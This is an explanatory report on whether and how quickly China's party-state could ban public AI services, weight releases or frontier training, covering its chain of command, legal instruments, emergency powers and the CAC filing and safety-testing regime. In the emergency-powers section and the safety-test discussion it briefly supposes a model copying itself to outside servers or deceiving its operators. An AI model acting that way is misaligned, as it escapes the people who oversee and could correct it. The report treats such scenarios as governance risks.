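# China's capacity to ban advanced AI quickly at home

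## Who could order an AI ban in China and what it would cover

China is a one-party state in which the Chinese Communist Party directs the government at every level. Writers on Chinese politics call the two together the party-state. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot develop some of the most capable AI models outside the United States, and Chinese regulators have enforced binding rules on AI since 2022. China is therefore important to anyone who wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks.

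In *How China Thinks About AI*, the American journalist Derek Thompson (2026) sets out the common argument that the United States must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but cannot do so unless China does, and China won't. "China won't" is a claim about what Chinese leaders want. People often add a claim about what those leaders could do, which is that a one-party state could stop faster than any democracy if it decided to. Whether that is true depends a good deal on exactly what it would be stopping.

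### Three different bans

A ban on public services would forbid companies from offering the AI products it covers to the public. Chatbot apps would shut down, but the models behind them would stay on company servers, where engineers could keep using and improving them.

A ban on releasing weights would bar developers from publishing or handing over a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines without asking the developer. DeepSeek, Alibaba and several other Chinese firms publish the weights of their models, which are known as open-weight models.

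A ban on training would forbid the development of new models of the banned kind, even in private. Existing models could stay in use.

For proposals to prohibit superintelligence, the ban on training matters most. The main concern is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. That could happen inside a laboratory before the model reaches any customer, so closing public services would not prevent it. Banning the release of weights would help somewhat, because outsiders can build on a published model and nobody can recall the copies once they spread, but the developer would still have the original. The campaign group Pause AI therefore asks for a halt to AI progress itself, through a treaty that China would also have to sign, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.

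Chinese law currently regulates public AI services most strictly and training least, which is nearly the reverse of what proposals for an AI ban require. The central rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of AI rules for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, explains that the Interim Measures apply to companies that serve the public in mainland China. A service able to sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and complete either a filing procedure or a lighter registration. The Measures do not cover companies that only do research or use their models in-house.

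The government has only just begun to set up export controls on model weights. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including some related to large models, to China's catalogue of technologies subject to export bans or restrictions. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reported that the comment period would end on 15 November and that registration before export would begin in parallel. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a ministry spokesperson explained that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to a place abroad. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers therefore counts as an export, but letting foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface does not.

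Under the draft, open-source release gets an automatic licence, which is close to approval on application, and technology already in the public domain is exempt. Within a week, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Open release is therefore still allowed for now, but officials could begin a ban on releasing weights by no longer granting these licences.

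Training a model requires no comparable approval. None of the seven sets of rules that 解 and colleagues list requires a company to get a licence before it trains a large model. The closest requirement is ethics review, under which universities, research institutes and companies have had to submit AI projects to an ethics committee since March 2026. Three high-risk classes also need review by outside experts: systems that merge human and machine and strongly affect emotion or health, models able to steer public attitudes, and highly autonomous decision systems for safety-sensitive settings. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, does not fall into any of these classes just because it is powerful. A ban on training would need a new order, which few people in China could give.

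### The chain of command

The Politburo Standing Committee, a small group of leaders under General Secretary Xi Jinping, makes the most important decisions. Below it are the Party's central commissions, groups of senior officials that each guide policy in a field such as cyberspace, science or the economy. The State Council, China's cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, directs the ministries.

After the American and Chinese presidents agreed in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI, Sheehan mapped how AI policy moves through this structure in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* The ministries and agencies at the bottom of the chart have issued almost all of China's AI regulations. The bodies above them give political direction and approval and seldom deal with regulatory detail. However, the State Council itself issued the major development plans, the New Generation AI Development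 Plan in 2017 and the AI+ plan in 2025, which aims to spread AI through the whole economy. Real power lies with the Party, which acts through direct reporting lines or through Party committees inside state organisations. Sheehan warns that outsiders can barely see the turf wars and calls parts of the account informed speculation.

Three commissions matter most for AI. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, chairs the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi used to chair. Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Standing Committee, chairs the Central Science and Technology Commission. Xi chairs the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, Li Qiang is its vice-chair, and Vice Premier He Lifeng runs its office.

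The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has the most direct control over AI companies and belongs to both the Party and the state. It is also the office of the Party's cyberspace commission. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) quotes the State Council's description of this arrangement as "a single institution with two nameplates" and notes that the State Council lists the CAC under the Party's Central Committee, not among its own departments. The arrangement makes it quicker to turn a political decision into a regulator's order, because the commission and the regulator have largely the same staff, as far as outsiders can tell. It also makes the process harder to observe. By 2022 Chinese media had not reported any meetings of the commission, and the CAC, unlike most agencies, published neither its internal structure nor its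 budget. Foreign governments might well learn of an order to AI companies only from its effects.

The table follows Sheehan's account of who does what. Its last column is an inference from those powers, since no such ban exists.

| Body | What it controls in AI | Where it would count most in a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Binding rules, filing and testing of public AI services | Public services |
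| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning, computing infrastructure, coordination of AI policy among ministries | Training |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial uses, technical standards, testing and certification bodies | Public services and training |
| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Research strategy, money for national projects, advice to the leadership | Training |
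| Ministry of Commerce | Export controls | Releasing weights |
| Ministry of Public Security | Policing and law enforcement | All three, against those who disobey |
| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence work, testing for cyber vulnerabilities | Finding concealed training |

The NDRC has the most unusual role. After ChatGPT appeared, the top leadership apparently gave it the job of coordinating AI policy across the government but never announced this, and Sheehan could not establish how the coordination works or how well. Agencies also often sign documents jointly. Eight bodies signed MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), including the CAC, which used its Party title.

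The CAC could ban AI services offered to the public almost on its own, and the commerce and science ministries could stop exports of model weights through the catalogue they already manage. A ban on training would go against the State Council's AI+ plan. It would also go against the premier, who urged a "comprehensive push" in AI innovation and application in February 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026). Because no ministry can overrule the cabinet, a training ban would have to come from the Standing Committee or a commission that speaks for it.

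### Capacity and will

China's capacity to impose a ban quickly depends on whether officials would carry out the order, and how fast. Whether the leadership would give the order is a separate question, but evidence about the leadership's will is often treated as evidence about capacity, and vice versa. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that when Xi visited Washington in September 2026 and said that AI must stay under human control, neither government agreed to slow anything down. That is evidence about will, and it doesn't show what the CAC could do in a week with firm instructions.

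Opinions differ sharply on whether China could impose a ban quickly. Many people assume that a party with no courts or opposition to fear can act overnight. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Is CCP authoritarianism good for building safe AI*, describes the Chinese approach to companies as "do it and we might shut your company down or put you in jail". The case of the ride-hailing company DiDi is hard evidence for this view. On 2 July 2021, two days after DiDi raised $4.4 billion on the New York stock exchange, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) opened its first cybersecurity review, suspended new user registrations and soon ordered app stores to remove DiDi's apps. DigiChina points out that Chinese law did not require approval for the share sale. The CAC did not publish a draft rule requiring reviews of such listings until eight days after it opened this one, and a year later it fined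 the company $1.2 billion. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, also cites the for-profit tutoring industry, worth tens of billions of dollars, which the government wrecked with little hesitation in the same period.

China's written AI rules would matter in a ban because they gave the CAC its registry of AI services and its testing regime. An order to shut services down would go to the companies on that registry. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), foreign commentators commonly make the mistake of dismissing the rules as worthless because Xi can ignore them at will.

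The opposing view focuses on the people who would have to carry out a ban. *Local detours on a narrow path*, which examines how a proposed treaty against superintelligence would work in China's political system, argues that Chinese regulators lack independence and face pressure from the central government, local governments and business. Such regulators enforce whatever their superiors currently prioritise. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, also dispute the picture of a comprehensive top-down system and find that local governments steer firms more with money than with commands. Local governments have their own stake in AI. Beijing and several provinces began including artificial general intelligence, a machine as capable as human experts across fields, in local programmes from 2020, according to the Jamestown Foundation (2025). Liaoning,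 a province in the industrial north-east, wants an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. Officials there who obeyed an order to stop AI development would have to give up a target that affects their promotion.

Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of cases. DiDi was a single company with a well-known app, and the CAC had to instruct only it and a few app stores. Local industrial policy involves thousands of officials and firms, most of which Beijing does not directly observe. An AI ban could resemble either case. If only a few companies have the chips and engineers to train a banned model, DiDi is the better guide, and a ban on training might be quicker to enforce than its broad scope suggests. If cheaper methods let dozens of firms, universities and city-backed laboratories train one, the sceptics have the stronger case.

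### Swings between promotion and control since 2017

Chinese leaders' willingness to restrict AI has changed considerably over the past decade. The Carnegie Endowment divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods and suggests that policy shifts because leaders loosen control to let companies grow when they feel technologically weak, and tighten it when they feel strong.

The "Go-Go Era" ran from 2017 to early 2020. The State Council's plan aimed to make China a global leader in AI by 2030. MOST took charge, and the CAC played a marginal role. Provinces competed with subsidies and research parks. China's share of worldwide equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017.

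In the "Crackdown Era", from 2020 to late 2022, the leadership believed China had largely caught up in AI, and the economy, which grew 8.4 percent in 2021, seemed able to absorb the damage from a crackdown on technology companies. Regulators halted the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group at the last minute and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) became the dominant technology regulator and wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

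The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended that confidence, a month after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. China's economy grew 3.1 percent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent the following June. In this "Catch-Up Era," the CAC at first used its old methods. Its April 2023 draft rule for generative AI required training data and outputs to be true and accurate, a standard no developer could meet. Scholars objected publicly, Baidu and other companies lobbied privately, and the final Interim Measures in July were milder. The NDRC signed them second, ahead of five other bodies, and the order of signatures reflects rank in Chinese officialdom. The episode is also evidence about China's capacity to impose a ban, because companies and academics persuaded a powerful regulator to soften its rule within three months.

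The "Crossroads Era" began in early 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model restored the leadership's confidence in Chinese technology while the economy stayed weak. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of that year. Technological confidence and economic growth had previously risen and fallen together, and Carnegie declined to predict which would prevail once they diverged. The pattern Carnegie describes is based on too few shifts to forecast how leaders would respond to a danger they have never faced.

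Since then, China has mostly promoted and controlled AI at the same time. The index of official documents in zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy* lists a plan to promote AI in software on 2 September 2026, a new version of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September, and the export proposal a month later. In May 2026, the CAC, NDRC and MIIT issued a joint policy on AI agents that aimed both to speed up development and to strengthen security. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) calls this combination a familiar playbook. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled a 2023 analysis with a Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Zhang's *Progressive AI regulation* (2026) describes China's approach as a series of fast, targeted responses to concrete problems, in contrast to a single overarching AI law, which China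 still lacks.

China has kept regulatory tools even after the political climate that produced them changed. The CAC built its algorithm registry during the crackdown. When the leadership changed course to help companies catch up with ChatGPT, officials kept the registry and adapted it to generative AI.

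## How fast a decision becomes a binding rule

After the Politburo Standing Committee decides on a ban, officials still have to make it binding. For the few companies that the CAC already deals with regularly, a phone call might be enough. A written rule covers everyone else, such as a university group or a city-backed laboratory that officials in Beijing haven't contacted, and it allows officials to impose penalties. Chinese law provides for several kinds of written rule, and generally the quicker one is to issue, the weaker the penalties it can create.

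### The instruments, from slowest to fastest

| Instrument | Who issues it | Public comment | Heaviest penalty it can create | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The legislature or its standing committee | At least 30 days, with exceptions | Any criminal punishment, up to the death penalty | Months to years, or one meeting in an emergency |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Yes, unless the State Council decides otherwise | Closure of a business, but no detention | Often years |
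| Ministry rule | One or more ministries, or the CAC | Generally at least 30 days | A small fine | About five weeks at the legal minimum, usually months |
| Joint notice | Several agencies together | Not required by statute | None of its own | Days or weeks once the agencies agree |
| Informal guidance | Any regulator | None | None on paper | Hours or days |

The full National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, meets once a year. Its standing committee, which is separate from the Politburo Standing Committee, passes most laws in between. Under the NPC's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the committee normally considers a bill at three meetings before voting on it, or at two if there is broad agreement. The committee met from 25 to 28 August 2026, according to NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026), and its next numbered session closed on 6 November.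 At that pace, a bill that needs three meetings takes at least four months.

Drafting usually takes far longer than the readings. The CAC published its first proposals for amending the Cybersecurity Law in September 2022. The amendments had their first review three years later, in September 2025, as Singh reported for the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*. Legislators passed them on 28 October, and they took effect on 1 January 2026.

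Under the Legislation Law, only the legislature can make rules on crimes and their punishments, limits on personal freedom, and the expropriation of private property. A ban that made training a frontier model a crime, or that let the state take over privately owned chips, would therefore need a vote of the NPC or its standing committee. The legislature can delegate some of these powers to the State Council for up to five years, but not the power to create crimes.

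Administrative regulations, which the premier signs, rank just below laws. The State Council's *行政法规制定程序条例* (2017), its procedure for making regulations, requires it to report drafts that involve major policy changes to the Party's central leadership. The NPC Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) allows a regulation to create every administrative penalty except those that restrict personal freedom, so a regulation could order a company to close. Regulations can be slow to make. The one on network data security took more than three years to go from the CAC's draft of November 2021 to entry into force in January 2025. The State Council can move much faster by issuing a decision or an order, which is shorter and has a lighter procedure.

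Most of China's AI rules are ministry rules, which have the tightest legal limits. Under the State Council's *Regulations on Procedures for the Formulation of Rules* (2017), a ministry may not add to anyone's obligations without a basis in a law or in a regulation, decision or order of the State Council. If a subject falls under two or more departments, they must write the rule together, and a rule that one of them issues alone is void. Drafts generally stay open for comment for at least 30 days, except where the law requires secrecy. The regulations also require 30 days between publication and entry into force, but ministries can skip that wait where national security is at stake or where delay would hamper enforcement. The shortest regular route for a ministry rule therefore takes about five weeks.

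Where no law or regulation covers the conduct, the only penalties a ministry can create are warnings, public criticism and fines. A State Council notice, *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知* (2021), caps those fines at 100,000 yuan, about $14,000, or 200,000 yuan for harm to life, health or financial security. Fines of that size would barely affect a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on computing. A ministry has to ask the State Council for a higher limit. It can apply the heavier penalties in an existing law if the conduct already violates that law, but training a powerful model does not in itself violate any law.

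No body outside the government enforces these limits. A company that thinks a ministry rule contradicts higher law can ask the State Council to review it, but that keeps the review within the government. The CAC reviewed DiDi before any rule required it, and leaders in a hurry could treat AI companies the same way. The limits still influence officials when their superiors aren't pressing them, and they matter to local officials, who are safer citing a published text than a rumour of what Beijing wants.

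Agencies can avoid much of this procedure by issuing joint notices, under titles such as "notice" or "opinions", that rely on laws already in force. The central authorities used such documents against cryptocurrency trading and for-profit school tutoring in 2021. A notice cannot lawfully create a penalty, but it tells officials in every province what to stop and which existing powers to use.

Informal guidance is the fastest instrument and the hardest to see. A regulator calls in a company's managers and tells them what to do, and the company complies because the same regulator controls its approvals. Guidance is easy to reverse because nobody has to admit that the policy changed. Its serious weakness as a lasting ban on training is that it binds only those who receive it. A new laboratory would not know of the ban, and a foreign government that wanted proof of a Chinese halt would have no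 written rule to examine.

### The Interim Measures in 126 days

The CAC published its draft of the Interim Measures on 11 April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, and took comments until 10 May. It adopted a revised text at an internal meeting on 23 May, 42 days after publishing the draft. It published the final version 51 days later, on 13 July, and the rule took effect 33 days after that, on 15 August. The whole process took 126 days.

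The longest delay was the seven weeks after the CAC adopted the text. Six other bodies still had to agree to it: the NDRC, the ministries of education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. No public record explains the delay, but the most likely reason is bargaining among the agencies. If so, an order from the top could shorten this stage more than any other.

The text changed a great deal over those months. *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), by the law firm Han Kun, compares the draft with the final version. Both versions punish violations under existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, where those laws apply. Where they don't, a provider that refused to correct a violation or committed a serious one faced a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan under the draft, and regulators could suspend or terminate its service. The final version has no fine, and regulators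 can only suspend the service.

Such changes are usually attributed to lobbying, which certainly took place, but there may also be a legal reason. The draft's maximum fine equaled the State Council's cap for ministry rules, so the CAC had the power to set it. Terminating a service looks much more like closing a business, a penalty that ministries cannot create on their own. Lawyers in the other agencies could have objected on that ground without any concern for the industry. The CAC gave up an explicit power to end an AI service permanently, but it kept a power to suspend one with no maximum length, which may have much the same effect in practice on a company that loses its users.

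Other revisions took duties away or made them easier to meet:

- The draft required a security assessment and an algorithm filing before any generative AI service opened to the public. The final version requires them only for services able to sway public opinion or mobilise people.
- The draft's demand for true and accurate training data became a duty to take effective measures to improve the data.
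- When a model produced forbidden content, its developer had three months to retrain it so that it would not do so again. The final version still mentions retraining but sets no deadline.
- The duty to check every user's real identity became a duty to sign a service agreement with registered users.

The CAC also added an article, unrelated to control, on sharing computing power and opening up public data for training. It removed research and in-house use from the rule's scope.

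Regulators kept or gained some powers that would matter in a ban. During an inspection, a provider must explain where its training data came from, how large the dataset is and how its algorithm works. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other bodies block it, so a ban on public services could cover American chatbots as well as Chinese ones. The final version also requires companies to hold any licence that a law or State Council regulation requires for generative AI services. No general licence existed, but the clause would apply to one introduced later.

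A ban might not follow this timetable. The Interim Measures were contested, and the leadership wanted a rule that companies could accept, so the CAC had reasons to listen. Officials drafting a ban on the leadership's orders would face fewer objections and could write a shorter text, but they would find it harder to define what the rule covers. The Interim Measures had to describe services that anyone can find in an app store, whereas a rule against training would have to separate forbidden models from ordinary ones, perhaps by the amount of computing used, in terms that inspectors could check inside a data centre. China has no such definition in force, and writing one could take longer than the comment period if nobody drafts it in advance.

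### Emergency powers

In an emergency, the standing committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress, may pass a bill after a single meeting. Government agencies can issue temporary orders even faster, and China used both methods at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On 26 January 2020, three days after the lockdown of Wuhan, three agencies jointly suspended all trade in wild animals until the epidemic ended. On 24 February, 29 days after that order, the standing committee adopted a permanent national ban on eating wild land animals and trading them for food, which took effect the same day. However, the government could justify that ban by the epidemic, and the wildlife trade, unlike AI, was not a national priority.

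Several standing powers need no vote. Under the Cybersecurity Law, the State Council can order or approve temporary measures, such as restricting network communications in a particular area, where national security, public order or a major sudden incident requires it. Temporary restrictions can last a long time. Before the law existed, the authorities cut Xinjiang, a region in the far west, off from most of the internet for about ten months from July 2009. But this power is poorly suited to stopping AI training, because a training run takes place inside a data centre, on chips that exchange data over an internal network. Cutting the building off from the internet would inconvenience the engineers and might stop a model from spreading, but the run could continue.

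The amendments in force since January 2026 put AI into the Cybersecurity Law for the first time. Under the new Article 20, the state supports research on AI algorithms and the building of computing power, and also "strengthens risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision". The English text comes from Cowhig's *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (2026), a translation of an article by the legal scholar Zou Xuegeng, who reads Article 20 as putting security into the service of development. Article 20 gives ministries the statutory basis they need to add to companies' duties on testing and monitoring AI. It would be a stretch to use it to ban training, since it commits the state to supporting training. The amendments also raised the highest fines under the law to 10 million yuan, but these apply to breaches of network security duties that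 have grave consequences, and developing a model is not such a breach.

In February 2025 the Party and the State Council issued a new National Emergency Response Plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The plan divides monitoring, warning and response among agencies. The legal force comes from the Emergency Response Law, whose revised version took effect in November 2024. It lets governments prohibit the use of equipment, close premises and halt business activities that could make the harm worse. In incidents that threaten public security, police can also control the electricity supply in a given area.

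These powers would fit a loss of control that had already begun. If a model at a Chinese laboratory copied itself to outside servers, the local government could shut the data centre that day, without a new rule or comment period. The law also covers prevention, and it defines emergencies to include sudden events that may cause serious harm but have not yet done so. The word "sudden" limits broader use, because a steady advance toward superintelligence, with no accident along the way, is hard to describe as a sudden event. Governments also have to lift emergency measures once the threat is under control, although they may keep those needed to prevent a recurrence.

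None of these powers clearly authorises a lasting ban on training, but officials could stretch one to cover a ban of a few months while the State Council prepared a more durable rule. Using the emergency law this way would be easiest after an accident, which makes it less suited to proposals for stopping before a disaster.

### The missing AI law

The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards an Artificial Intelligence Law, and scholars had published a proposed text by that August, as DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) recounts. More than three years later, China still had no national legislation devoted to AI, according to 覃's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a report in the business outlet Caixin on 4 November 2026.

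The 2026 plans published on 11 May show that a comprehensive AI law was still far off. The State Council's plan called for faster work on such a law, together with rules on data, computing power and algorithms, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The legislature's plan was less committed. It asked the bodies concerned to research and draft the legislation, with deliberation to follow as circumstances allowed, according to the *Legal Daily* interview *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法* (陈, 2026). This is the category for bills still in preparation. The bills the legislature meant to advance that year dealt with road traffic, teachers, social assistance, healthcare and childcare, as Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) reported.

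Officials have promised several times since then to move quickly. An NDRC spokesman said on 31 July that the government would speed up work on the AI law, and compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, according to the news site TMTPost (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the NDRC, repeated the promise and described the law as the main framework for a wider set of AI rules. Three days later the legislature's standing committee adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities, and ratified the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Even if an AI bill had its first reading in December 2026, three readings at the usual pace would take until about April 2027.

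The law under discussion would be an odd way to impose a ban. In a *Legal Daily* interview, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants lawmakers to put innovation first and remove obstacles to AI development, such as those in the supply of data. Zhi prefers to regulate particular uses of AI first and to pass a general law only once legislators understand the technology and the industry well enough. But Zhi also proposes moving algorithm filing and security assessment from ministry rules to a higher level of law within three to five years, which would give them more "legal authority and enforceability" (*AI governance calls for effective legislation*, China Daily, 2026). Penalties at that level could include closure, a power the CAC lost in 2023.

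Shenzhen and Shanghai passed China's first local AI regulations in 2022, and in 2026 Jiangsu, Guangdong, Hangzhou, Nanjing and several other provinces and cities were drafting their own, according to Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026). The new drafts repeat national requirements on security assessment and content, and some add duties to explain algorithms. But all of them are still laws to promote AI, and Hangzhou's has a whole chapter on open source. A local regulation cannot legally block a national ban, because its provisions lose force once they conflict with a later national law or State Council regulation. In practice, though, a ban would require local officials to stop work that their own legislature had just told them to promote.

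A ban on public AI services would not need the AI law, at least at first. The CAC can suspend services under the Interim Measures, and a State Council decision could make the closure permanent. A ban on releasing model weights would not need the law either, since it could use the pending export catalogue.

The State Council could ban training by issuing a decision. That would give the ministries the legal basis they lack for adding to developers' obligations, and they could follow with a joint rule setting out definitions and inspections in as little as five weeks. The State Council could also use a decision to require a licence for training above some threshold, which ministries cannot do on their own, and then grant none. In principle this would take weeks, provided the State Council was willing to reverse its own AI+ plan and someone had already worked out what to forbid.

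The legislature would act later, to create new crimes or make a temporary licence requirement permanent. It would probably have to act sooner if the ban came from an international treaty, because its standing committee ratifies important agreements, as it did in November for the World AI Cooperation Organization. The committee could vote on ratification at a single meeting, but negotiating the text would already have taken months or years.

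## The filing system for AI services and what it can stop

China would hardly need a new rule to ban AI services that are open to the public. The CAC already decides which of these services may launch, and it could close them through the same local offices and app stores that check them beforehand. It has built this system in layers since 2022, so a company with a single chatbot may have to go through several procedures.

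### Who has to apply

The oldest layer is algorithm filing, which was introduced by rules that took effect in March 2022. Those rules cover recommendation algorithms, the software that picks what people see in a news feed or shopping app. A company whose service can sway public opinion must enter its details in an online CAC system within ten working days of launch. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023), a guide from the law firm Han Kun, sets out the steps. The company must submit information about itself, including a document on who is responsible for algorithm safety, before it can submit the algorithm and the product with its own assessment of the algorithm's safety. The CAC has 30 working days to process the filing, but officials often ask for more material, and in 2023 companies usually waited two to three months. Rules on deepfakes from late 2022 extended the duty to companies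 that only supply the technology for someone else's service.

Generative AI services face a heavier procedure. Article 17 of the Interim Measures mentions only a security assessment and an algorithm filing, but the CAC also runs a separate filing for generative AI services under the same Measures. Lawyers now speak of "dual filing", the term used in Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide to national laws.

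A company must complete this generative AI filing (*bei'an*) if it offers the public a model it trained itself, or an open-weight model that nobody has filed and that it runs on its own servers under its own name. An app that calls a filed model needs only the lighter registration (*dengji*) with the local CAC office. According to *企业AI备案了吗？* (朱 and 吕, 2026), by two lawyers at Jincheng Tongda, a company can write its own prompts, connect the model to its documents or fix the format of the answers and still need only registration. If it retrains the model so heavily that it ends up with a model of its own, it should file. No published rule specifies how much fine-tuning requires a filing. The lawyers advise looking at whether the weights changed, whether the model's abilities changed and who controls the result.

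Companies often misunderstand the filing requirements. In one case that 朱 and 吕 describe, a firm added a question-and-answer feature to its product by calling another company's filed model, and assumed that company's filing covered the feature. Inspectors from the local CAC office disagreed and made the firm correct the omission.

On paper, all of this applies only to services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people. None of the AI rules defines that phrase, and by 2023 officials were reading it broadly. According to 解 and 赵, almost any service open to unspecified users could qualify. A test version with enough users could count, as could a tool sold to a business that used it to answer the public.

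| Procedure | Who must complete it | What they submit | Who handles it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Providers of recommendation, ranking, search and synthetic-content services; suppliers of deepfake technology | Company details, algorithm details, safety self-assessment | CAC, online | 30 working days by rule, two to three months in practice in 2023 |
| Generative AI filing | Companies offering the public their own model, an unfiled open-weight model or a heavily retrained one | Model source, training data, abilities, safety measures, content controls | Local CAC office takes the application, national CAC completes the filing | No limit in the Interim Measures |
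| Registration | Apps and features that call a filed model directly | Operator, model used, service offered, safety duties of the app | Local CAC office | No limit in the Interim Measures |

### What the safety tests measure

Since 1 November 2025 companies and reviewers have had a national standard to work from, GB/T 45654-2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft the standard. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, not mandatory. But it is meant to support filing and registration, so a company that ignored it could expect trouble with its application.

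The main tests are these:

- **Training data.** The company samples every source before collecting from it and again afterwards. If more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", it may not use the source. A reviewer then checks at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, and at least 96 percent must pass.
- **Answers.** The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and updates it every month. At least 90 percent of the model's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks.
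- **Refusals.** The model faces at least 500 questions that it must refuse and at least 500 that it must answer. The second set has to include questions on China's political system, ethnic groups and national heroes, so a model cannot pass by going silent whenever politics comes up.
- **Operation.** The company keeps a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, updates it weekly, employs people to monitor the service and cuts off users who keep entering illegal content.

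Of the 31 risks that reviewers look for, eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state, separatism, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Twelve are commercial wrongs or violations of other people's rights, such as leaking trade secrets or invading privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable answers, apply to sensitive uses such as medicine. None of the 31 concerns a model that deceives its operators, copies itself to other machines or helps to build a stronger successor. A model far more capable than any now in use could pass the review if its answers were acceptable.

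A few requirements do apply to development. Companies must check their code for vulnerabilities and their models for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), and they must repeat their safety assessment after a major update. CSET's editors doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the standard while Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models often.

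### Why a filing works as an approval

In Chinese administrative practice, a *bei'an* is in principle a company's notification to an authority, which keeps a record of it. Algorithm filing still resembles this, since a company can launch first and file afterwards. Generative AI filing differs because a company must complete it before opening the service, and the CAC can delay it by asking for more material or by not answering.

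Apple's experience shows how much the filing matters. Its filing to offer Apple Intelligence, the AI features of its phones, in mainland China went through on 8 July 2026. Tiger Brokers' *Apple's AI Service for China Receives Official Green Light After Two-Year Wait* called the filing the key qualification for a launch. Outsiders don't know how much of the two-year wait was due to the review and how much to Apple's arrangements with Chinese partners, which reportedly include Alibaba. On 15 July, the day the CAC announced the filing, a test version appeared on mainland iPhones for about an hour before Apple withdrew it, according to the brokerage Longport.

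The CAC may have had a legal reason to call the procedure a filing instead of a licence. Ministries cannot create licences, so using a filing let the CAC gain much the same control in 2023 without asking the State Council.

Private companies do much of the checking. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT and told their developers that they lacked the required licence, according to 解 and 赵. App stores now have to verify that an AI service complies before they list it, according to Chambers. Apps that are already running must show the name of the model they use and its filing number, so a store, a journalist or a rival can spot an app without a filing number.

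Services must file before they open, so a general filing deadline would make little sense. The CAC's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), sets none, although firms that sell compliance advice sometimes write of filing deadlines in 2026. Two narrower dates do exist. Rules on companion AI, meaning chatbots that offer sustained emotional interaction, took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance*. Apple has given developers whose apps in the mainland store generate content with AI until 31 January 2027 to submit their compliance information, and new apps must include it from the start, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). A developer who uses someone else's model may also have to upload the agreement that allows it.

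### How fast the register has grown

| Date | Generative AI services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

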